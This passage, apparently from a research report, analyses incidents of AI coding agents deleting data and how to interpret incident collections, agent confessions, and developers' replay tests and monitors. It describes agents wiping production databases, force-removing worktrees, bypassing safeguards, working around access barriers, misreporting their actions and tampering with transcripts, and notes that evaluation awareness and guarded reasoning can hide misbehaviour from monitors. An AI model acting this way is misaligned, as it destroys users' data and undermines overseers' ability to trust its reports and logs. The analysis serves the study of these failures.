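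Al Hasan and Biswas didn't try to infer what users meant by their prompts, because public issues often leave the prompts out. That was sensible, but it means their data can't show whether unclear instructions were to blame. Both GitHub studies also draw on Claude Code's issue tracker, so some deletions probably appear in both, and adding the totals would count those deletions twice.

The widely reported figure of 698 incidents comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly acting against the user's wishes. The search covered five months from October 2025 and was restricted to posts with an image or a link to a chat:

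1. Keyword searches returned 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, of which 516 had the lowest qualifying score.

The team does not report what share of the incidents involve deletion, and the scoring rule would make that figure hard to use here anyway. A post scores 5 only if a mundane explanation is less plausible than one related to scheming, and the scoring model was told to assume a mundane error when in doubt. These rules are meant to keep capability errors out of the count, but the collection still includes Antigravity's deletion of a D: drive, which looks like a mistake in a file path. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited capability may explain the database deletions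 better than scheming does.

The paper also gives the probable command in the DataTalks.Club case, reporting that Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` on a production system holding 2.5 years of student submissions.

### One event, several entries

Collections differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database groups all reports of an event under one number. It lists the Replit deletion as Incident 1152, which *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites. The Centre's collection counts the same deletion at least twice. Software had grouped five posts about Replit, but they spanned 93 days, so the reviewers split them into five incidents. Two of the five describe the deletion of the production database, which happened three months before the collection period began. Two others describe a single deletion of a codebase.

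The Centre's method can also merge separate events. It treats 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory as one incident, although Claude Code deleted at least two home directories in late 2025. Counting every post separately would make the total far less accurate, because 112 of the 895 posts concerned a single case in which an agent deleted a user's email. The file-system study probably counts one event twice, since two of its entries, one from a security blog and one from Reddit, appear to describe the same Antigravity deletion.

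The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards, a small share of which involve agents that delete data. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, combines several developers' losses. Another, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers the Centre's entire study, so one "incident" in the monitor can correspond to 698 in another collection.

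The AI Incident Database is similarly broad. Its incident 1697, for example, concerns a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track a woman. The database's total therefore cannot be used to estimate the number of deletions by agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so it has a commercial interest in a large number. Its count is weaker evidence than the academic collections and should not be added to theirs.

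### Why the counts are not rates

A failure rate requires the number of times an agent could have failed, and none of these collections has it. The number of cases in a collection is roughly

$$N = S \times p \times q$$

where *S* is the number of agent sessions, *p* is the chance that a session includes a destructive mistake and *q* is the chance that such a mistake ends up in the collection. Only *p* describes how agents behave. Developers can estimate it from their own session records, but outsiders usually see only *N*.

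The Centre's count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter increased only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But that comparison doesn't account for growing use, and companies released several new coding models during those months. If the number of sessions tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post about a failure, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in agents' behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also list wider use and changes in reporting as possible causes.

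The Centre's later figures are also easy to misread. If the Centre still counts in the same way, the rise in July 2026 was a return to the level of late winter. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The July figure is about ten a day, roughly the same rate as in the original study, which found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. The headline of OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) presents the July increase as a record.

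Some users are also more likely than others to report an incident. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the Centre's cases in 2026. An office worker whose agent deletes a spreadsheet may never mention it on X. The counts cannot be used to rank products either. Claude Code has more reports than Codex in the file-system study, but it may have had more users, or users more inclined to file issues.

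Collections of incidents include almost no near misses, since few users report a deletion that did no harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Most of these records are security findings, but 92 are failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. They compare their registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation. NASA warns that reports to that system can't be used to estimate how often something happens.

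This gap also distorts the figures for severity. Suppose agents make 1,000 wrong deletions, of which 50 are unrecoverable. If users report half of the unrecoverable deletions but only 4% of the others, the collection will contain 25 unrecoverable losses and 38 recoverable ones. Unrecoverable losses will then make up 40% of the collection, when their true share was 5%. These numbers are invented, but 40% is also the share of unrecoverable losses among reports with a known outcome in the file-system study.

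### Kinds of loss and failed recoveries

The collections are better evidence of the ways in which agents lose data. Three users' reports in the file-system study all end in a deletion, but they probably have different causes:

- A user asked Claude Code to remove a directory only if it was empty. The agent ran `rm -rf` on it, although it contained files that existed nowhere else. The ordinary command `rmdir` would have refused to delete it, so the agent could have used the right command without a separate check.
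- Claude Cowork copied 110 legal documents before deleting the originals. The files on the machine were empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud, so the copies were empty as well. The agent had taken a precaution but hadn't checked that it worked.
- A user interrupted Claude Code, and its shell lost track of the current directory. The agent then ran `rm -rf *` in the main project folder when it meant to empty a build folder.

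The first case fits learned carelessness best. The second is hard to call careless, because a cautious engineer would also make a copy first. The third is mostly a capability error caused by a fault in the harness, although printing the directory would have prevented it.

Of the reports with a known outcome, 23% ended in total data loss and 17% in partial loss. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. People lost personal files they had never backed up and code they hadn't yet committed to git. In one case, Claude Code deleted three days of work that a user had set aside in git by running `git stash drop`, a command that the project's instructions prohibited.

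The Centre's study found milder harms, most of them limited in scope, low in severity or easy to reverse. But it includes many lies and fabricated results, which may do no lasting damage to data. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret because it includes exploits, and a leaked password cannot be made secret again. Neither study shows how likely a typical user is to recover a deleted file. But the file-system study contains enough permanent losses, across many users and products, to show that backups often don't exist when an agent makes a mistake.

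In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account of what had happened. Carrying on can make a recoverable loss permanent, because new files may overwrite the disk space that the deleted ones occupied.

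## What a viral report can show about causes in training

A public report of a deletion can usually show that an agent destroyed something and what harm the loss caused. Linking the loss to the model's training takes much more evidence, and the companies that run the harness and train the model hold most of it.

### Evidence that could identify a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three types. System factors include training and the harness, and contextual factors include the request and the available tools. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. These errors come just before the harm, and the other factors make them more likely. Learned carelessness would be a system factor, but a user would see only the error it led to, such as a command the agent ran without checking.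 An unclear request or a gap in the model's knowledge could lead to the same error.

The table lists the evidence that would help to tell these causes apart and how much of it a typical viral post contains.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What a typical viral post contains |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript, with every command and result | What the agent had in its prompt when it acted | A few screenshots, mostly from after the loss |
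| The model's reasoning before the command | Whether the agent considered what the command would hit | Almost never anything |
| The exact model and its standing instructions | Whether a prompt, and not the model, encouraged the action | The product's name and sometimes the model's |
| Repeated runs from the same starting point | Whether the action was a tendency or a rare slip | Nothing |
| A comparison model with different training | Whether the training made the difference | Nothing |

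The reasoning matters because agents often leave things out of their messages to users. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on a test that contradicted the written specification. It reports that the agents' reasoning showed they had recognised the contradiction in 97% of the episodes, but their reports to the user disclosed it even partly in only 55%.

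Repeated runs matter because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different commands. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can use them. In this investigation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined an incident in which an Anthropic model attacked a software project unrelated to the security exercise it was doing. The incident wasn't a deletion, but the same method would work for one.

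The investigators had the complete transcript and the model's unabridged reasoning. They edited the harness's summary of the session from just before the attack and let the model continue from there, with a simulator generating the results of its commands. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and the model kept attacking in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Someone who saw only one of those three runs might have concluded that the model ignores prohibitions, even though it did not attack in the other 22.

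Järviniemi and colleagues also compared models across 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. They could not confidently credit the improvement to alignment, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment. They suspect that training that favours finishing the task contributed to the original attack, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training.

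A cleaner comparison would use two copies of one model that differ only in whether damaging bystander data reduced their reward during training. Only the developer of a leading commercial model can make such copies of it. Even a developer can struggle to identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

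Users often can't get the records either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may depend on logs held by the company they are complaining about. Even with good logs, it can be hard to tell whether an agent broke a rule. When a program checked records of the agents' tool calls against written rules, it caught 63.6% of the runs that broke one. The figure rose to 79.8% once the harness explicitly recorded details such as the user's permissions, because that information had often been buried in conversation.

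### What an agent's confession is worth

The agent's confession is often the most quoted part of a viral report. Crane and Lemkin each got one by questioning the agent after the loss, and Lemkin included the accusation in his question.

The model writes a confession like any other text, from a prompt that now includes the deletion, the user's question, and often the user's anger. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a self-explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever drove the original decision, so the model may make up a plausible story. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may give misleading reasons out of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

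Parts of a confession can still be accurate. An agent that writes "I didn't verify" may be correctly describing a transcript that shows no check before the command, though anyone who read the transcript could say the same. If the agent also writes "I panicked", it is describing a motive, and the transcript may contain no evidence of one.

One study closely resembles the situation after a deletion, because the researchers told models they were wrong and asked them why. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify the text written by a teenager. The researchers then revealed the mistake and coded the explanations from 603 sessions. Only four contained language blaming the text or the set-up. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. Its judgments also depended most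 on the stereotypes it described.

In the study, models almost never blamed anything but themselves. If an agent accepts blame nearly every time, its acceptance in a particular case is weak evidence that the fault lay with the model and not with the request or the permissions. The researchers counted words and did not measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show that these explanations were false, and DeepSeek V4 may well have diagnosed its bias correctly.

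Models also confess to things that aren't true of them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to get confessions from models with deliberately implanted flaws. A control model with no such flaw still produced a specific and sinister-sounding confession, whose details depended largely on the question. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives confession rates for four traits that nobody had trained the models to have. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. One of the traits was inventing citations, which many models do sometimes, so a few of these confessions may have been true. But the gap between the models suggests that some confess much more readily than others.

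An incident at the University of Cincinnati shows how much wording and setting can matter. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a research group's agent that another agent had told not to install a tool. Cuadros, who ran the system, later discussed an article about the tool with the agent and said "continué", meaning only that it should keep talking. The agent took this as approval and, six hours after the other agent's instruction, installed 107 software components and overwrote the list of its existing skills.

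The agent explained itself differently each time:

- When Cuadros told it to stop, it said that it had misread "continue" as authorisation, which points to unclear instructions.
- In an unprompted report to the other agent, it described a technical failure caused by a missing piece of software.
- In a structured interview later, it described a violation of policy.

A screenshot of any one of these would have suggested a different cause. Cuadros and Maiga recommend structured interviews over unprompted reports, but they treat an interview as the agent's own account and base their factual claims mainly on the system's logs.

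When nobody has accused them, agents often understate what they did rather than exaggerate their guilt. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which examines rule-breaking in simulated office work, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied after 12 of 20 violations. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically correct their mistakes. In 96.4% of answers, the models said they admit them explicitly, but they did so in only 22.9% of observed cases. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of their own tendencies correlated at only 0.04 with their measured behaviour and made harmful behaviour look rarer than it was.

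A model's answers under questioning can also differ from its actions during a task. In the UK investigation, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking when the researchers gave it the same information and let it continue the task. An agent that writes "I should have asked first" may therefore have made that judgment only when someone asked for one.

There is also good evidence that self-explanations contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict what a model would do, with and without its explanations, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to a text would reverse their decision, and larger models were much better at this. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models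 to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as how much each feature of a product should count. The models could then report those weights fairly well.

These results make it wrong to dismiss every explanation a model gives of its own behavior, especially if it is one of the large models that run coding agents. But a model that can report a preference can't necessarily identify the preference's source. An agent might correctly report that it tends to skip checks on routine commands and still have no record of the training runs that caused this.

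An agent's confession is best used to suggest an experiment. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If the session was saved, a developer could replay it many times on a copy of the system, adding a plain statement that the volume held live data. The false belief probably mattered if the agent usually stopped, but it was not the cause if the agent usually went ahead.

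### A worked example

Suppose each deletion has exactly one main cause among the four explanations. A reader starts with the probabilities in the second column of the table, then reads a post about an agent that wiped live data and apologised for not checking. Such a post is about equally likely under all four explanations, because any wrong deletion looks careless afterwards and agents apologise readily.

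Bayes' rule gives the new odds between two explanations. With *T* for learned carelessness, *C* for capability error and *R* for the report,

$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(C \mid R)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid C)}$$

With the invented numbers below, the odds go from 0.67 to 0.71, which is hardly a change.

| Main cause | Before the post | Chance of such a post | After the post | Chance of reasoning that notes the risk | After the reasoning |
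|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned carelessness | 20% | 0.90 | 21% | 0.30 | 54% |
| Unclear instructions | 25% | 0.80 | 24% | 0.10 | 20% |
| Excessive permissions | 25% | 0.85 | 25% | 0.10 | 21% |
| Capability error | 30% | 0.85 | 30% | 0.02 | 5% |

The last two columns add the agent's reasoning just before the command, which few posts include. Suppose the developer releases it, and the agent had written that the database might be live but that it would go ahead anyway. An agent making an honest mistake would rarely write this, so the probability of learned carelessness rises to 54%. If the agent had instead confidently called the database a test copy, and that false belief were six times as likely under capability error as under each of the other causes, the probability of learned carelessness would fall to about 8%.

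Even 54% is probably too high. The reasoning suggests that the agent was reckless, but it could have learned recklessness from human-written text, a possibility the four explanations leave out. A comparison model would address this more directly. Suppose the model skips the check in 40 of 100 replays, while a copy that lost reward for damaging bystander data skips it in 10. If that result were ten times as likely under learned carelessness as under each of the other explanations, it would raise the probability of learned carelessness from 21% to 73%, without counting the reasoning as evidence.

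### Accidents caused by people

Human engineers have mistakenly destroyed live data for decades, so a report that an agent did the same does not by itself show that reinforcement learning was the cause. In January 2017, for example, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the company's main database while trying to repair a copy of it.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the site ran on a primary database server and a secondary one that held a continuously updated copy. A surge in load, partly from spam, broke the copying. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and refill it from the primary. They emptied it, but the program meant to refill it hung without a useful message. One engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way and decided to empty the directory again, but ran the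 command on the primary. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already removed around 300 GB.

The suspicion about leftover files was also wrong, because the program normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. So the engineer deleted something on the wrong machine to get past an obstacle that didn't exist. The agents at Replit and PocketOS seem to have done nearly the same thing.

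The regular backups had also been failing, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. The receiving server rejected the emails reporting the errors because they lacked a required signature. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier for a test. By its own estimate, the company still lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

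Four weeks later, an employee at Amazon's cloud business mistyped a command and disabled much of its S3 storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the employee was authorized and was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a system used for billing. One incorrect input removed a larger set, including servers that S3 needed to find its data and store new files. The service took more than four hours to recover. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. If an agent made this kind of mistake, it would look like a capability error that excessive permissions made worse.

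The Steam accident of 2015 involved no live operator. The Linux version of Steam, a program for buying and playing games, contained a script that could delete nearly all of a user's files. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* transcribes a bug report from a user who had moved Steam's folder to another drive and left a link in its place. Steam crashed, reinstalled itself and seemed fine, but the user then found that their files were gone, including those on a 3 TB external backup drive.

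People who read the script pointed to these two lines, which are some distance apart in the file:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line tries to enter the script's folder and save the folder's path in STEAMROOT. If that fails, STEAMROOT stays blank, and the second line starts deleting from the top of the file system. A check that STEAMROOT wasn't empty would have prevented this. The programmer had put the comment "Scary!" above the deletion, as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015).

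That comment is the nearest human equivalent to an agent's written reasoning. Somebody apparently saw the danger and left the line in without a check, and that detail shifted the odds most in the worked example. People evidently can do this without the training in question, so even incriminating reasoning isn't enough to show that training was the cause without a comparison model.

These accidents don't show how often engineers make such mistakes. Training could still make agents more prone to them, but a wiped database or an unchecked path is not evidence of that by itself.

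### Who reports and what spreads

The best-known reports tend to come from people with an audience, such as Lemkin and Shumer. Hua and colleagues' prominent examples include an agent that deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta. A student who loses a folder of coursework may also post about it, but few people will read the post. We therefore can't learn much about how common deletions are by counting famous cases. We can't calculate a rate from the wider collections either, because they don't include the total number of sessions.

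Publicity can also help the user. Replit's chief executive publicly promised Lemkin a refund, which Hua and colleagues describe as a matter of goodwill. They note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A user with a large loss therefore has good reason to make the complaint public and dramatic. The complaint may still be true, but a dramatic account will probably give more attention to the agent's apology than to the hour of dull commands before it.

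The press also prefers stories in which the agent confesses. PC Gamer's headline on Replit and Live Science's on PocketOS both quote the agent's confession, and Crane mentioned the confession in the title of his post. An agent that deletes a database and reports it plainly makes a worse headline. Because readers mostly see cases where the agent said afterwards that it knew it was breaking rules, they may think agents usually know this.

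The people involved also have reasons to prefer particular causes. Computing reports that Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and Railway blamed his agent. Companies that sell backups, permission controls or safer databases can use the same story to advertise their products. OpenAI's "honest mistake" explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions, quoted by Willison, may be correct, but it suits the company that trained the model.

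Training rarely comes up in these arguments, mostly because neither the user nor the hosting company can see it. Their silence is not evidence against the agent having learned carelessness in training. But it does mean that a reader of such a post who blames reinforcement learning is usually relying on general views about AI rather than on anything in the case.

### Why the reports still matter

Reports can reveal failures that a developer's own tests miss. According to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*, Valve said that the Steam bug had affected a "handful of users" and that it couldn't reproduce the problem. It added checks anyway. The user's report was useful because it described an unusual step, moving the folder, that Valve might never have thought to test.

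A few reports can also be enough to find an immediate cause. OpenAI needed only a handful to identify the conditions under which GPT-5.6 most often deleted home directories. Investigators who have the records can go further, as the UK researchers did when they turned a single incident into 100 test scenarios for eight models. But nobody can open a model and find the line that made it skip a check, the way Valve's users could read the faulty line of code.

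Investigators could trace more of the reported incidents to their causes if the evidence were preserved. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, including the agent's reasoning, and give investigators access on request. Users can help by saving the session before they ask the agent to explain itself, since a long argument afterwards may push the original commands out of the model's context and gives the model more of the user's claims to agree with.

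The agent should not be able to edit those records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026. According to Hua and colleagues, the agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed. Hua and colleagues propose a system in which software in the harness signs a fingerprint of the log after every recorded action and sends it to the user, who can then detect later changes to those entries.

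## Rates of destructive behaviour measured by developers

A company that runs an agent for its own staff can also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can estimate failure rates, which public collections of incidents can't provide. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such estimates in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Both rely heavily on replays, in which they cut off a recorded session partway and let a model continue from there.

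### How OpenAI replays coding sessions

The obvious way to compare two models would be to watch both in ordinary use. But people tend to give a stronger model harder work and let it run for longer, so a higher rate of damage could come from the work rather than the model. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by starting both models from the same points. OpenAI used it to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 before releasing Sol:

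1. The researchers took recorded coding sessions from inside the company, some with GPT-5.5 and some with a pre-final version of Sol, and cut each one off at a fixed point.
2. Both models continued from each of these points for one turn, which covers everything the agent does before it hands control back to the user.
3. Another model made up the results of the agent's commands, because running them for real could have changed live systems. It worked from a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, read-only connections to outside services, and the original session.
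4. A monitor, also a model, judged the agent's reasoning and gave the turn a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4.

OpenAI tested how realistic the replays were by showing Sol a real session next to a replayed one and asking which was real. Sol chose the replay 42% of the time. It would have chosen a perfect imitation half the time, so the replays were close to realistic but sometimes recognisable. OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' real use of Sol is better support for the method, because it showed increases of a similar size.

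### Severity 3 and the wrong virtual machines

Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Most of what the monitor flags is milder, such as overstating how well a task went. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and it had not seen any from Sol.

OpenAI gives four examples of severity 3: deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get past security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Only the first is a deletion, so a severity-3 rate could rise or fall while deletions stayed the same.

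Sol's cleanup of three virtual machines the user hadn't named happened during real use inside OpenAI. Sol had looked for the authorised names in one namespace, a part of the system with its own list of names. It then chose other machines and force-removed their worktrees, which are extra working copies of a git project. Git normally blocks the removal of a worktree that contains unsaved edits, but forcing the removal overrides this protection. Sol stopped after the user objected.

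The missing names were a clear warning sign, which the HOME error lacked. Sol could have searched another namespace or asked.

### The increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol

Secondary reports put Sol's severity-3 rate at 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart, so these decimals may not be exact. If they are right, the rate rose about sixfold, from 30 to 190 per million turns.

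A ratio like this is sensitive to chance when one of the rates is so small. In a simulation of 100,000 turns, for example, 0.003% would be three events, and that count could easily halve or double by chance.

Some of the increase may also come from better detection, because the monitor relies on the agent's reasoning and Sol is more open in its reasoning about planned deletions. But better detection could explain a sixfold increase by itself only if the monitor missed at least five of every six serious cases from GPT-5.5. That seems like too many, so Sol probably behaved worse.

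### The decrease from Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next comparison, two months later, had the opposite result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol 73 (0.135%). Treating the flags as independent random events puts the true reduction between 30% and 70%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

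Flags at severity 1 or 2 also fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. However, Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which the PocketOS agent did just before it deleted the production volume.

OpenAI published four severity-3 examples for Astra, none of which is a deletion. In one, the user asked for fake users in a staging workspace. When the normal route rejected the request, Astra used an administrative connection to write the users directly into the database. As in the public deletion cases, the agent changed a database to get past an obstacle, but here it added records, and the database was a test copy.

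Astra's improvement could look larger than it was, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the exclusion only removes tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

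Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which makes its misbehaviour harder for a monitor to spot. If, to take hypothetical rates, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a reduction of 30% instead of 53%. The problem is probably smaller for deletions than for subtler misbehaviour, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone.

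Sol's openness could thus have inflated its numbers in both comparisons, making it look worse against its predecessor and its successor alike.

### Why the two comparisons don't share a scale

Sol appears in both simulations, with a reported rate of 0.019% in July and 0.135% in September. The same model can't have become seven times worse in that time, so most of the difference must come from how the rate was measured.

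OpenAI had widened the monitor's list of misbehaviour from 6 categories to 11, so the monitor had more to flag. It had also chosen the tasks differently. In July, the replays started from sessions with GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of Sol. In September, they started from sessions with several models, and OpenAI used only tasks that involved at least one tool call and had a workspace it could reconstruct. Excluding tasks without tool calls would tend to raise the rate, because an agent that issues no commands can't delete anything.

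In the direct comparison, Astra was about half as bad as Sol, even though its rate of 0.063% is about three times Sol's July figure of 0.019%. Ratios are safer to use than rates here because each ratio comes from a single simulation. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Astra still had about three times as many serious flags as GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because the five added categories may have affected the models differently, but it is a reason not to assume that Astra undid all of the earlier increase.

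### A test with a separate score for destructive actions

OpenAI reports destructive actions separately for its simulated workplace tasks. The agent works in imitations of messaging, email, project management and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely.

Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. Terra and Luna, which are cheaper and less capable than Sol, both did so in 2.4%. These rates are much higher than those in the replays because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke destructive actions. The models were also tested without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which tells the agent when to stop and ask. With the policy, the rate was 0.0% for all four models.

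Another of OpenAI's tests measures how an agent reacts to a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so the training can't have targeted it directly. Most of the situations are low-stakes, and working around a barrier doesn't necessarily involve deleting anything, but an agent that stops at a credential error is less likely to delete a disk while trying to fix it.

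### What a low rate means in a million sessions

Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks come to

$$\frac{34}{54{,}218} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 627$$

serious flags per million tasks, or one in about 1,600. With so few flags, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 430 to 880. Sol's rate in the same simulation gives about 1,350.

A task here means a single turn, while a session usually has several. If each session had five turns with the same independent risk, about 3,100 in a million sessions would contain a serious flag. If a tenth of those involved a deletion, about 310 sessions would include one. The five turns and the tenth are invented figures, but they illustrate how file deletions could be "extremely rare", as OpenAI called them, and still lead to a steady stream of complaints from users of a popular product.

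The replays measure what a model tries to do in a simulated environment, not how many people lose data, and a sandbox or backup would prevent some of the lasting losses. The recorded work is also OpenAI's own, much of it done with the model set to its highest reasoning effort, so OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

### Anthropic's synthetic production system

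For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a test for reckless actions. The agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is under time pressure and can't ask a person for guidance. Another model simulates the results of its commands, as in OpenAI's replays, but Anthropic invented the whole situation to elicit destructive actions.

Anthropic counts two kinds of failure, destructive and ineffective behaviour. An agent is destructive if it does something harmful that nobody authorised, such as disrupting other users or services. It is ineffective if it refuses before establishing that there is a real problem, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. Counting both is sensible because an agent that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score.

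Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives total failure rates from Anthropic's chart of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These totals combine both kinds of failure, so the 25.0% for Opus 4.5 is not a rate of destructive behaviour alone. Some of the improvement may have come from agents that gave up less easily.

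### Replays from just before the damage

For the second test in the same card, Anthropic searched transcripts of real internal Claude Code sessions for cases where Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had acted destructively, for example by deleting files, killing jobs or forcing git operations without explicit permission. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action, had both models choose the next action and used another model to judge that choice.

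According to the summary's reading of the chart, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18% to 25% of replays and Opus 4.6 did so in 40% to 48%. These rates don't show how often the models act destructively in normal use, because every replay starts at a point where a model is known to have done damage.

A set of transcripts drawn only from Opus 4.6's failures biases the comparison against Opus 4.6, because it contains the situations that Opus 4.6 handles badly and leaves out those that only Mythos Preview would get wrong. Anthropic therefore used transcripts from both models. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, but the size of its lead varied greatly between them.

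For its card on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic made the replays more thorough. Each model could now take up to eight actions, since a model may investigate before it does any damage. Commands to read a file returned the real file from the original session, and a model simulated everything else from a long description of the session's environment. The researchers took transcripts from several Mythos and Opus versions and averaged the results.

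Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but its destructive actions tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code. Both models were more destructive than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also bypassed safeguards and went beyond the request more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as overeagerness and an apparent regression.

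Anthropic also reports flagging destructive behaviour in only 1% to 2% of sessions. Although this is 16 to 32 times Astra's 0.063%, it doesn't show that Claude is more destructive, because Anthropic counts whole sessions while OpenAI counts single turns. Anthropic's list also includes bypassing git hooks (scripts that check code before git accepts it), which many users would not strongly object to. Anthropic's own figures vary widely between tests. Mythos Preview scored 0.3% on the synthetic tasks and around 20% in the replays, so a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

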